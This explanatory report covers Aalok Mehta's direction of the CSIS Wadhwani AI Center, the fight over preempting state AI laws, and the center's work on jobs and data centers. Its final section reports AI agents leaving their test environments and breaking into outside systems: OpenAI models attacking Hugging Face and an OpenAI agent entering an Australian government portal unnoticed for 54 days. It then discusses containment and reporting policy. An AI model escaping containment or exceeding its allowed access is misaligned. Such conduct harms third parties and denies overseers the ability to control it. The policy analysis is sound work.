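# Aalok Mehta and the CSIS Wadhwani AI Center since November 2025

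## The change of director and the stated research priorities

Aalok Mehta has directed the Wadhwani AI Center since November 2025. He previously worked on AI policy at OpenAI and then at Google. The center is the artificial intelligence policy program of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan, nonprofit think tank in Washington, D.C. The center's staff write reports on AI, testify to Congress and brief officials in private. Admiral Arleigh Burke and David Abshire started CSIS at Georgetown University in 1962, and it became independent in 1987. CSIS now has more than 275 full-time staff, who work on defense, foreign policy, economic security and technology, and global development.

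CSIS launched the center on April 3, 2023, under its original name, the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies (CSIS 2023). Romesh Wadhwani, a CSIS trustee and Silicon Valley entrepreneur who has founded and led software and AI companies, committed $5 million to fund it. The center initially focused on national security. It was meant to help officials understand fast-moving technologies, including AI, biotechnology, advanced computing and semiconductors, and their implications for the United States and its allies.

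The founding director, Gregory C. Allen, suited that brief. He had been director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which worked to speed the military's adoption of AI, and CSIS (2022) had hired him a year earlier to run a project on AI governance. He became best known for his work on export controls, the rules that limit which chips and chipmaking machines American and allied firms may sell to China. SEMICON Taiwan's conference biography, *Mr. Gregory Allen*, most prominently features two reports he wrote on the subject, in 2022 and 2024. In his Senate testimony, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Allen called the effort to keep China from getting advanced chips and the means to make them the most strategically significant step Washington had taken in the AI race.

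### From Allen to Mehta

CSIS seems never to have said publicly when or why Allen stopped being director, but he had done so by the end of July 2025. On July 1 CSIS advertised the job in *Director* (2025), which gave a deadline of August 1 and a salary range of $250,000 to $295,000 but did not explain the vacancy. On July 30 the center hosted Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The event page, CSIS's *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios* (2025), listed Allen as a senior adviser. In CSIS's transcript of the event, Navin Girishankar, who runs the economic security and technology department, which includes the center, introduced Allen as "our senior researcher on AI".

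CSIS (2025) named Mehta as director on November 4, 2025. The announcement does not mention Allen at all.

Allen stayed at CSIS as senior adviser and kept hosting the center's podcast, *The AI Policy Podcast*, whose feed has 19 episodes dated between November 5, 2025, and April 14, 2026. On April 16, in an eight-minute episode called *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*, he announced his departure from CSIS and introduced Mehta as the new host. The published summary includes no reason for his departure. Mehta's first episode, on May 28, covered Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI and an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump had just postponed. Allen has since founded Decision Tree Research, a firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies, and started *The AI Power Podcast*, which covers much the same subjects as the old one. He goes by "former director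 of the Wadhwani AI Center" on the new podcast. CSIS also changed leaders in 2026, when General Joseph F. Dunford succeeded John Hamre, who had been chief executive since 2000.

Allen continued to host the center's podcast for more than five months after Mehta arrived, so it is easy to attribute Allen's opinions from that period to Mehta. In a December 2025 episode, Allen argued against letting the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. He was also still the host when the podcast covered the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026. Allen told the senators that CSIS "does not take policy positions" and that he spoke for himself. The same rule applies to Mehta, so any position from the center belongs to whoever signed it, not to the institution.

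### Mehta's background

Allen came to CSIS from the Defense Department, whereas Mehta's government career was civilian. Mehta advised the leadership of the Federal Communications Commission on wireless and competition questions, and worked on broadband, 5G and autonomous vehicles at two White House offices, the National Economic Council and the Office of Management and Budget. As a senior appropriations staffer in the House of Representatives, he worked on funding for technology, cybersecurity and financial regulators.

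Mehta ran US policy at OpenAI when the company launched the image generator DALL-E 2 and then ChatGPT. He later worked as a senior adviser to SeedAI, an AI policy nonprofit, and as responsible AI policy lead at Google, where he worked on testing, evaluation and legislation around the world. His doctorate from the University of Southern California was on AI competition between the United States and China. His CSIS biography also describes a 2023 fellowship in India and Sweden, where he studied how social safety nets can soften the effects of job shifts caused by new technology.

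This is close to what CSIS had asked for. In its July notice, CSIS required industry experience and some time in government or academia, and sought an authority on AI competitiveness, regulation and what both mean for national security. Allen specialized in chips and defense, while Mehta specializes in domestic regulation and how AI companies deal with governments. China is the subject they share.

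### The three priorities

CSIS named a director in its November announcement and set out three research subjects for the center, all under the heading of future US leadership in AI.

The first priority CSIS listed is "innovating and competing across the full AI stack." A stack here is a set of layers that depend on one another, and CSIS named three. Data centers are the buildings full of chips where models are trained and run. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Applications are the products that people and firms use. Applications need models, models need data centers, and data centers need chips and a great deal of electricity, so a shortage or a rule at one level soon affects the others.

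The phrase was already in use in Washington. At the July event, Kratsios explained why the Trump administration wanted to export the American stack as a package. He said a technology chief at an American company is used to choosing a cloud provider, then a model, then an application, and to playing the sellers off against each other. A technology minister abroad doesn't do that every day and may just want something that works. Allen replied that Chinese suppliers already offer turnkey systems, which can win a sale even where each American component is better. On this view, the United States could lead in chips and models and still lose customers. This is a broader view of competition than the one behind export controls, which mostly concern the bottom layer of the stack and what to withhold from a rival.

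The second subject is the economy: "managing AI's economic impacts, supporting workforce transitions, and enhancing AI literacy and upskilling". A workforce transition is the movement of people into other work when a technology reduces the number of jobs in their field. Governments can ease it with retraining or income support. AI literacy means knowing enough about the tools to use them and to notice when they are wrong. Upskilling is training for more demanding work, often within the same occupation. Literacy and upskilling do most for people who keep their jobs but have to do them differently. If AI removes large numbers of jobs, workforce transitions and the safety nets that Mehta went to India and Sweden to look at matter far more. CSIS does not say in the announcement which outcome it expects.

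The workforce priority is also close to the interests of the center's founding donor, the Wadhwani Foundation. The foundation's stated mission is economic development through job creation, and job training is one of its main programs. CSIS does not connect the two, and Mehta's fellowship is enough to explain his own interest in the subject.

The third priority is "governing AI responsibly amid intensifying global competition". One camp in this debate holds that safety rules slow American companies down and so help China. Kratsios took roughly that line in July, when he said that fear had driven the Biden administration's AI policy and that startups should be able to innovate without being scared of state laws. The opposing camp thinks a serious failure by an unregulated system would damage American AI more than the rules would, because customers and voters would stop trusting it. Mehta's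 statement in the announcement asked for both "responsible development and broad adoption". Most people in the debate say they want both, and he did not say there what he would give up when the two conflict.

### Workforce and defense

The center's program page divides the work differently. At the end of October 2026, CSIS's *Wadhwani AI Center* described research on national and multilateral governance; geopolitics, including semiconductor export controls and the balance of power between states; and national security and defense, including how the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies can responsibly adopt AI faster. Both the page and the announcement cover governance and international competition, but only the announcement gives prominence to workforce policy and AI literacy. Only the page treats defense as a separate research area; in the announcement, Girishankar mentions national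 security, but it is not one of the three priorities.

The difference is weak evidence of a new strategy. CSIS seems to have written the program page's description while Allen was at the center and left it unchanged, because the sentences about the center's influence since 2023 and its advice to officials also appear word for word in the job notice of July 2025. The center has still continued its defense work under Mehta. The same page features a commentary from October 2026 on what China has learned from the drone war in Ukraine, and Kateryna Bondar, a fellow at the center, has carried on her military research. Most likely, CSIS announced what it wanted Mehta to add and saw no need to restate what the center already did.

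The podcast changed in the same direction, but less. Under Allen, the description of *The AI Policy Podcast* listed regulation, innovation, national security and geopolitics. The version that names Mehta replaces "innovation" with "economic impacts". Mehta's second episode as host, with Arun Gupta of the NobleReach Foundation, was about moving technical talent between companies and government and about how AI is changing opportunities for young workers. Allen had also covered AI and jobs, in an October 2025 interview with the labor economist Harry Holzer, shortly before CSIS announced Mehta's appointment.

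### Independence from the industry

Mehta has worked for two of the companies whose conduct the center now analyzes, and the center exists because of a technology entrepreneur's gift. Such arrangements usually raise concerns about bias even when everyone involved is honest, because people who have worked inside a company tend to find its reasons persuasive, and an institution that needs donations has reason to avoid offending donors.

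The worry has some basis in the job notice, which makes the director responsible for securing the center's budget, finding new grants and managing relations with funders. The job also calls for regular contact with senior company leaders. Fundraising is an ordinary duty for a think tank director, but here the person who writes about AI companies also has to raise money for an organization that several of them support. CSIS's undated list *Corporations* puts Amazon in the top band of $250,000 and up, Google and Microsoft between $100,000 and $249,999, and Meta and Nvidia between $50,000 and $99,999. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on it. The Wadhwani Foundation is in the top band of CSIS's companion list, *Foundation and Nonprofit*.

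These are gifts to CSIS as a whole, and the lists do not show how much of the money reached the center. The problem also predates Mehta. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and RTX, all large defense contractors, are in the top corporate band, so a skeptic could have asked the same question about Allen's work on military AI. Some donors have quite different views of AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker known for supporting work on catastrophic risks from AI, gave between $100,000 and $249,999.

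CSIS answers with both rules and disclosure. It says in *Ethics & Accountability* that its scholars are independent, that it does not lobby or represent outside interests, and that strict conflict-of-interest policies govern its staff. It commits in *Financial Information* to updating its donor list every year and naming each project's funders on the page of the publication or event they paid for. *Our Donors* covers gifts of $5,000 or more in the fiscal year that ended on September 30, 2025, about five weeks before CSIS announced Mehta's appointment.

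CSIS deserves credit for disclosing a good deal. The Quincy Institute, a think tank that keeps a public database of the funding of 50 American think tanks, sensibly argues that acknowledging a funder or a possible conflict does not impugn anyone's intellectual independence; it gives readers something to judge by. But CSIS's disclosures have gaps. The top band has no upper limit. The note on Mehta's conversation with Gupta credits "general support to CSIS", which means that no project sponsor paid for it, but does not identify who provided the general support. The ethics page describes the conflict rules as strict but does not set out their terms, so an outsider cannot tell from it whether a director must stand aside from work on a former employer. Girishankar's tribute in the announcement called Mehta an "investor", among other things, but neither the announcement nor Mehta's biography explains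 what he has invested in.

None of this is evidence that money or past ties have biased the center's research. There are also good reasons to hire from the industry. Mehta ran OpenAI's US policy during the launch of ChatGPT, so he knows how a company decides what to tell a government, which few academics or career officials do. His published arguments are a better test than his résumé of whether that knowledge comes with a bias, starting with those on state AI laws, where the companies have a great deal at stake.

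## State laws, federal rules, jobs and data centers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, in an attempt to stop states from regulating AI on their own. The order followed months of lobbying by AI companies. OpenAI and Google led the campaign, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025). Mehta, who used to work for both companies, opposed the order the next day in CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, five weeks after CSIS named him director.

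A president cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one by passing a federal law on the same subject (preemption), and a court can strike one down. Trump's executive order therefore targeted state AI laws indirectly. It told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge them in court. Mayer Brown (2025), a law firm, lists the main legal theories: that a state law unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce, or that existing federal law overrides it. The order also gave the secretary of commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation identifying "onerous" state laws. States with such laws could lose the part of their Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program money that does not go to building networks. Federal agencies can also consider attaching a similar condition to other grants. The order calls for national legislation but sets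 no date for it.

The administration had already tried to get Congress to pass a moratorium that would temporarily bar states from making or enforcing AI laws. Senators voted 99 to 1 to strip it from the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, and an attempt to put a similar provision in the annual defense bill also failed. The final order was milder than a leaked draft. It puts more emphasis on working with Congress and says the administration will not seek to preempt state laws on subjects including children's safety and data centers. Mehta read these exemptions as a sign that the White House knew how popular such laws are.

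### Mehta's four objections

Mehta accepts part of the administration's case. State legislatures considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and governors signed more than 100 of them, on subjects from deepfakes to frontier models. He expects this legislation to cause real problems in coming years, as state privacy and data breach laws already do, especially for small businesses and startups. But he objects to pushing back on the states before there is anything to replace their laws.

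He argues first that the public does not want this. In a Gallup survey he cites, 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, while 9 percent wanted development as fast as possible. If Washington overrides state laws with no federal rules in place, he expects people to distrust AI more and adopt it more slowly, at a time when China is investing heavily in adoption. The survey is good evidence that Americans want rules, but weaker evidence on this dispute, because the 80 percent could include people who want a single federal law. Mehta also offers no evidence that the order would slow adoption, and disputes over federalism probably affect few people's decisions about whether to use a chatbot.

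He also calls the urgency false. He writes that there is little evidence that state laws have significantly affected the pace of AI development, and that they often address well-documented harms. Fragmentation may well become a bigger problem without a federal standard, but he sees no need for an immediate response. He also doesn't think the states should rely on a promise of later legislation, since Congress has been working on a comprehensive privacy law for more than 20 years.

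The other two objections concern state lawmakers and foreign governments, whose cooperation the administration needs. State lawmakers are trying out rules for a technology that is hard to regulate, and Mehta thinks Washington should learn from the results and stop treating the lawmakers as opponents. He quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 description of a state as a "laboratory". American companies would find it easier to expand abroad if countries had similar AI rules, but Mehta doubts that the United States can argue for that while it has no law of its own.

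### Preemption and moratorium

Mehta's argument depends on the difference between preemption and a moratorium. He calls preemption "a worthwhile goal" but rejects a moratorium that comes with only "unsatisfying promises about future legislative action". Either would free companies from the state laws it covered, but only the kind of preemption he wants would replace those laws with a federal AI law. He advises the administration to delay its plans and first build a federal bill from what the states have learned and from practices that already have broad support, such as model cards, in which developers describe a model's tests and limits, and scaling frameworks, in which they commit to stronger safeguards as models become more capable.

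Historical precedent supports his position. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews how Congress treated earlier technologies, from aviation to genetically modified food, and finds that it does not usually override state law without a federal replacement. The paper also cites a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless a federal scheme regulates private actors there. If that applies to AI, a moratorium on state laws with no federal scheme to replace them could be unconstitutional.

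The commentary also offers some evidence on whether Mehta's years in the industry have biased him. He opposed an order that his former employers had helped bring about, which suggests that he doesn't simply side with them. But his support for preemption in principle still suits the companies. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, reported that OpenAI's president helps fund a super PAC, a political spending group, that is trying to get state AI laws preempted.

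### The case for overriding state laws

*Congress Should Preempt Onslaught of State AI Laws*, which Castro wrote for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the opposing case seven months before the order. Castro argues that when each state sets its own rules for testing, deploying or labeling models, a company finds it nearly impossible to operate nationally, let alone compete with China and its single national strategy. He also argues that state laws come out worse because the few people who understand AI well enough to help write good ones cannot take part in hundreds of state debates at once. He says a single federal debate would get more of their attention.

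Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, puts more weight on small companies. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) would let states police harmful uses of AI within their borders, such as fraud and discrimination, and have Congress govern the national market, including how developers build models. A large company has hundreds or thousands of lawyers to handle audits and impact assessments, while a startup may have none. The paper cites a study of Europe's privacy law that found small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent.

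Perault and Ramaswamy base their legal argument on the dormant Commerce Clause, the doctrine that states may not burden interstate commerce excessively even where Congress has passed no law. Trump told the task force to use this theory, among others. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, and it stressed that farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate line for California, or stop selling there. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that a small AI developer may have none of these options. Someone who releases an open-source model cannot realistically keep others from deploying it in New York, and could face liability there without ever having done business in the state.

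This is the best argument on that side, and Mehta does not address it in his commentary. The argument is also compatible with much of what Mehta wants, because Perault and Ramaswamy ask for a division of labor and accept a good deal of state regulation. Much of the remaining disagreement is about what the federal law should contain. Castro wants narrow fixes for specific harms that existing law does not cover, and warns Congress against copying the European Union's broad AI Act. Mehta would start from developers' safety practices.

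### Do state laws already slow AI development?

The evidence for 2025 mostly supports Mehta's advice to delay. That advice would be much harder to defend if state laws were already slowing AI down, because waiting for Congress would then do real harm. In September 2025, Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that the feared chaos of conflicting state rules had not materialized. They cite a New York University count of 107 AI laws passed by 41 states in 2024. Twenty-two states banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material or other nonconsensual sexual imagery, and 17 passed laws on political advertising. Many of the remaining laws set up study bodies or funded research. Only Colorado put extensive requirements on developers, and very little of this legislation affects how anyone trains a model.

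None of the figures cited on the other side shows that a state AI law has delayed a model or driven a startup out of business. The 12 percent figure is about a European privacy law. Perault and Ramaswamy also cite an estimate that AB 1018, a California bill, could cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, but that estimate is for local government agencies, not startups. Castro counts bills introduced, most of which never become law.

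Still, Mehta claims only that there is little evidence, and a lack of evidence means less when the laws are new. Fu and Phillips-Robins thought conflict over model development was plausible and saw the strongest case for federal rules there, because the same few models serve the whole country. California, New York and Illinois have since moved into that area. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers their frontier AI laws, which are all built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Companies can follow similar laws more cheaply than conflicting ones, but each state can still add its own demands. Illinois now mandates third-party audits of frontier developers, a subject CSIS covered on the center's podcast in July.

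In Colorado, by contrast, Governor Jared Polis signed a law on May 14, 2026, that replaces the state's 2024 AI Act and relies mainly on notices. The 2024 act, which advocates of preemption had cited as a warning, was due to take effect about six weeks later and never applied to anyone.

### The dispute in 2026

On March 20, the White House sent Congress a legislative framework asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers the dispute from that point. The framework gave Congress a starting point, but the administration had already directed its lawyers to act against the states, and Mehta had objected to that sequence. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the framework did little to protect people and much to promote dangerous systems.

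Trump's June 2 order covered frontier models and cybersecurity. Hogan Lovells' *The narrowing window for AI policy* describes its main novelty as a voluntary government review of frontier models before release. Mehta discussed the order on Bloomberg the same day, in an appearance CSIS lists as "Mehta: Trump AI Order Replicates Existing AI Efforts". This criticism is milder than his December one, since a redundant order takes nothing away from anyone. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute saw more danger in the order. Its *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* warned that cooperation on cybersecurity could turn into government steering of the industry. If Mehta is right that the order mostly repeated existing efforts, it can hardly have increased the government's control by much.

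Two days later, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill close to the bargain Mehta had asked for. It would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years and require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would face audits twice a year. By Mehta's test, this was preemption rather than a moratorium because it came with federal duties. House Democrats still rejected it within hours, and unions and consumer advocates also objected. Mehta had wanted a federal framework that would be politically viable alongside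 preemption, which this draft was not, at least in June.

Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would bar new state obligations on AI developers only in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. It would not affect generally applicable law, protections for minors or rules for businesses that use AI. On November 19 Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which federal law would override only weaker state laws.

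A floor would give the public the federal rules that Mehta wants, but it would not give companies a single standard, because any state could still set stricter rules. A moratorium would spare companies from differing state laws but would not give the public those federal rules. Broadband Breakfast also raises the question of who decides whether a state law is "more protective", which could lead to years of legal disputes.

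Congress had still not passed a preemption law by early December. Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the elections to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though they could bring a federal standard. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that Trump, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. It would be hard to get a ceiling that blocks stronger state laws through the new House, or a strict minimum standard past Trump.

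### Mehta's predictions

Mehta predicted that opponents would almost certainly challenge the December order in court and that the litigation would waste federal and state resources. There have been many lawsuits, but the ones Broadband Breakfast describes challenge state laws rather than the order. The Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both sued over Colorado's act, and the legislature rewrote it before any court ruled. In August the department filed a statement supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of people, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Opposing such a ban is probably very unpopular, which fits Mehta's view that the administration was out of touch with the public.

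Evidence of the waste he predicted is easier to find. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. Colorado had repealed its law by then (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*). EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

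Mehta also thought the order was unlikely to have its desired effect. Illinois went ahead with its frontier law, which supports his view. Colorado is a partial counterexample because it backed down while two suits were pending, although Polis had expressed doubts about the act long before the order. Mehta's skepticism about Congress has held up best, since Congress had still passed no such legislation a year after he warned the states not to count on it.

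### Jobs, talent and data centers

The center has pursued its announced priority on AI's economic effects mostly through podcasts and events. It seems not to have published a full report on jobs or AI literacy; CSIS listed none among the recent work on the program page at the end of October 2026. Podcasts and events can bring in good guests, but they rarely commit the center's own staff to a forecast or recommendation that others can check.

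In their June episode, Mehta and Arun Gupta discussed the new US Tech Force, a federal program to recruit technologists, and how it could affect agencies' use of AI. Mehta's August episode with Adrian Brown came closer to the broader question of what happens to people whose work AI takes over. Brown runs Windfall Trust, which helps governments prepare for AI's economic impact. CSIS's *Planning for the AI-Powered Economy with Windfall's Adrian Brown* lists segments on capturing AI's effects in economic statistics, on a new social contract and on why AI is likely to concentrate wealth. The suggested reading includes a Stanford paper on AI's recent effects on employment and an essay that treats AI as a normal technology, so listeners get more than one view of how large the disruption will be. In September, Mehta also interviewed Maryam Mujica and Munjal Shah about how AI startups, the group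 at the center of Andreessen Horowitz's case, are dealing with regulation.

Data centers have received more attention. In June Mehta joined a CSIS panel on how to weigh their local costs against their wider economic and strategic benefits. Amazon, which builds data centers, supported the event, according to CSIS's *Data Centers, AI, and the Future of U.S. Strategic Competitiveness* (2026). On October 8 the center hosted Jasmine Sun, an independent writer who had reported from Wisconsin and Michigan on local opposition to data centers. Audible's *Jasmine Sun on What the AI Industry Got Wrong*, an interview with Sun, opens with the hosts' observation that people in the industry had worried for years about job losses and even human extinction but missed how angry the buildings would make people. States used to design their tax codes to attract data centers. Gallup found that seven in ten Americans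 now oppose having one built in their area, compared with 53 percent for a nuclear plant, according to The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI's advance?*.

This opposition also matters for the argument over state laws. Salo (2026) reported in *Backlash against data centers could cost the US its AI edge* that New York became the first state to pause new large data centers in July, while Republican governors in Montana, Wyoming and Missouri backed a White House pledge that developers would pay their fair share of energy, water and grid costs. A state that refuses to allow data centers could slow AI development more directly than most state AI laws do. Yet Trump's December order exempted data centers, among other subjects, from preemption.

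## AI agents that left their test environments, and calls to slow development

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents (models that carry out a series of actions on their own) had reached outside systems during tests. Two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *AI Agent Containment Failures* (CSIS, 2026) called the break-in the first attack of its kind.

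Federal policy at the time relied on companies' cooperation. Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration had rescinded a 2023 executive order requiring frontier developers to share safety test information. Trump's June order set up a voluntary review of models before release. One of the two OpenAI models had not been released, so even a strict review at release could have come too late.

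Mehta had already criticized the June order. On June 5, he and Lauryn Williams published a commentary whose title said that "accelerationists", people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, "still rule the roost". According to CSIS's *Between Acceleration and P(Doom)*, they argued that the order's light-touch approach was inadequate. This was much sharper than his remark on Bloomberg three days earlier that the order replicated existing efforts.

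### Mehta's diagnosis

Mehta (2026) argued in *Out of Bounds* on August 24 that the Hugging Face incident had exposed deep flaws in both the cybersecurity practices of frontier labs and the regulatory structures that oversee AI. On this view, OpenAI needs to repair its test environments and the government needs to fix its oversight of AI.

It also shows a gap in his December proposal that a federal AI law start from practices with broad support, such as model cards and scaling frameworks. An official would not necessarily learn from either that an agent had broken into another company's servers the week before.

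Mehta's specific recommendations are harder to establish than his diagnosis. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Out of Bounds*, a summary from a Mexican university, ends by calling for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of testing breaches and stronger evaluation requirements. But much of its wording follows CSIS's announcement of an event held the same day, so it is weak evidence of what Mehta wants.

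Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of certain powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene, according to UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act the same day. State attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, and Democrats on the House Homeland Security Committee asked for a briefing. The letter and the briefing request are both on the reading list for *Three More AI Hacking Incidents, and a Push to 'Pace the Frontier'*, an August episode of the CSIS center's podcast.

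### The case for mandatory reporting

The August 24 event was a joint project with the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), which studies the law of advanced AI. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat on the House subcommittee that covers cybersecurity, gave the keynote. Ian Reynolds of Hugging Face, the victim of the best-known attack, gave a technical account of it. Mehta moderated a panel with Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology; Mackenzie Arnold, who directs US policy at LawAI; and Matt Pearl, who directs the CSIS Strategic Technologies Program. The program listed no one from the companies whose agents had got out, who might have explained how a reporting duty would burden them.

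A month earlier, Toner (2026) called it an open secret among AI developers that an incident like this was coming. If so, both the companies and the government had time to set up reporting arrangements in advance.

Arnold made the most direct case for a law. In a statement that LawAI published, he said voluntary reports had "proven insufficient". He wanted mandatory incident reporting with the ability to investigate serious incidents, more visibility into how companies use models internally, and a defined government response, all in place before the next major incident. The power to investigate is important because a company's first account of its own failure may be incomplete or wrong, and officials would have only that account if the law required nothing more than reporting.

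Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16, and OpenAI identified its own models as the source five days later. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the case as proof that the country needs better requirements for sharing information. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, wrote in Tech Policy Press that Congress should find out what happened between Hugging Face repelling the intrusion and OpenAI noticing it.

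Five days is not very long, but Hugging Face had already detected the attack and made it public, so the case is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, points out that companies are under more pressure to disclose incidents that harm outsiders, while those inside a lab's own systems can stay hidden. The Center for a New American Security, a defense-oriented think tank, cites his warning that the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg" (CNAS 2026). Because companies mostly choose which incidents to disclose, nobody can use the known cases to estimate how common these failures are.

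Arnold soon had a stronger example from Australia, where an OpenAI agent got into a government statistics portal on June 18 during an internal test. OpenAI says it discovered the breach only on August 11, 54 days later, and it took another 30 days to report it (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). The Australian government found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Going by those dates, when Mehta's panel met to discuss the limits of the reporting system, OpenAI had known about the breach for almost two weeks and had not yet reported it.

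A reporting rule alone would have done little in the same case, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. Even a strict deadline would have shortened only the last 30 of those 84 days. Shortening the first 54 would have required better monitoring inside OpenAI, or someone outside with enough access to notice. Nobody knew during that time that there was anything to switch off, so a kill switch would not have helped either.

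Federal agencies have so far responded with advice. On October 20, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency issued ten practices for handling rogue agents, from preparation and detection to recovery and reporting. Townsend (2026) reported in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* that all ten are voluntary. Congress could still base a later law on them, because it often finds it easier to require a practice that agencies have already described.

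### Liability, safe harbors and abuse

The best objection to mandatory reporting is that it could produce worse information. Laseter, quoted by UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, thinks policy should above all maximize rapid disclosure and joint repair. He warns that rules that accidentally discourage voluntary reports could leave government and industry knowing less about new kinds of failure. A company that expects its report to be used in a lawsuit has a reason to investigate less thoroughly and to have lawyers write up the findings.

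The usual answer is a safe harbor, a rule that protects companies from some legal consequences if they meet conditions such as reporting promptly. The panel discussed safe harbors, liability for crimes committed by AI agents and how to prevent abuse of a reporting system, according to the outline in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*.

Computer crime laws mostly punish people who break in on purpose, and after a containment failure there may be no such person. Civil liability can fill part of that gap by making the company pay for the damage, which also gives it a reason to build better test environments. A generous safe harbor would weaken that incentive, but a narrow one would leave Laseter's problem unsolved. One possible solution is to bar lawsuits over what a company discloses while still requiring it to pay compensation for the harm.

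Both companies and officials could abuse a reporting system. A company might flood an agency with trivial reports, or report early mainly to get the legal protection. Officials might leak the details of a security hole, or use the reports against a company they dislike. These risks are reasons to draft the law carefully more than reasons to have no system, but such efforts tend to stall during drafting. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU AI Act and companies' own policies, finds broad agreement on frontier regulation, but also disputes over definitions and scope that have often blocked legislation in the past. A reporting law depends mostly on how it defines an incident. A definition that covers only harm to outsiders would miss the cases that worry Greenblatt.

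### Where the proposals differ

Other think tanks agreed with much of Arnold's list but emphasized different points. CNAS names four priorities: alignment science, which tries to make models do what their developers intend; internal risks; better flows of information; and more capacity at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates advanced models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that promotes innovation, recommends at least $84 million a year for CAISI, along with laws on incident reporting and whistleblower protection. The funding matters because CAISI can make little use of reports without staff who understand them.

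The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy begins with internal deployment, meaning a company's use of a model in its own operations, often before release. Its paper *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* also cites media reports that OpenAI had been warned its training approach could lead to this kind of incident. If those reports are right, a rule that requires disclosure only after an incident would have missed the best chance to prevent the attack.

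The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) usually favors faster technological progress, but *Control Failure*, a July newsletter on its site, also calls for monitoring development inside the labs, by regulators who have technical expertise and do more than check a model once before release. FAI sees the attack as confirming a 2024 warning from leading AI researchers that more autonomous systems would pursue goals in unintended ways.

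Others think this reading gives the technology too much credit. *Containment Failure* (2026), from the free-market R Street Institute, blames a "panic response" on descriptions that make language models sound like people, and analyzes the breakouts as a cybersecurity problem. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype steers regulators toward the wrong fixes. A company has some interest in the public attributing a breakout to an almost uncontrollably powerful product rather than a badly set up test, since the first explanation is more flattering.

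The government has to decide which failure to try to prevent. If weak isolation was the problem, ordinary security standards would cover most of it, and Mehta's complaint about the labs' cybersecurity practices fits that view. But weak isolation explains only how an agent could get out, not why it then attacked a third party. IAPS contrasts the Hugging Face attack with an earlier test in which a model left its environment because a simulated user had told it to, and went no further. The Hugging Face attack looks like a failure of both containment and training, and better isolation would reduce the damage from either.

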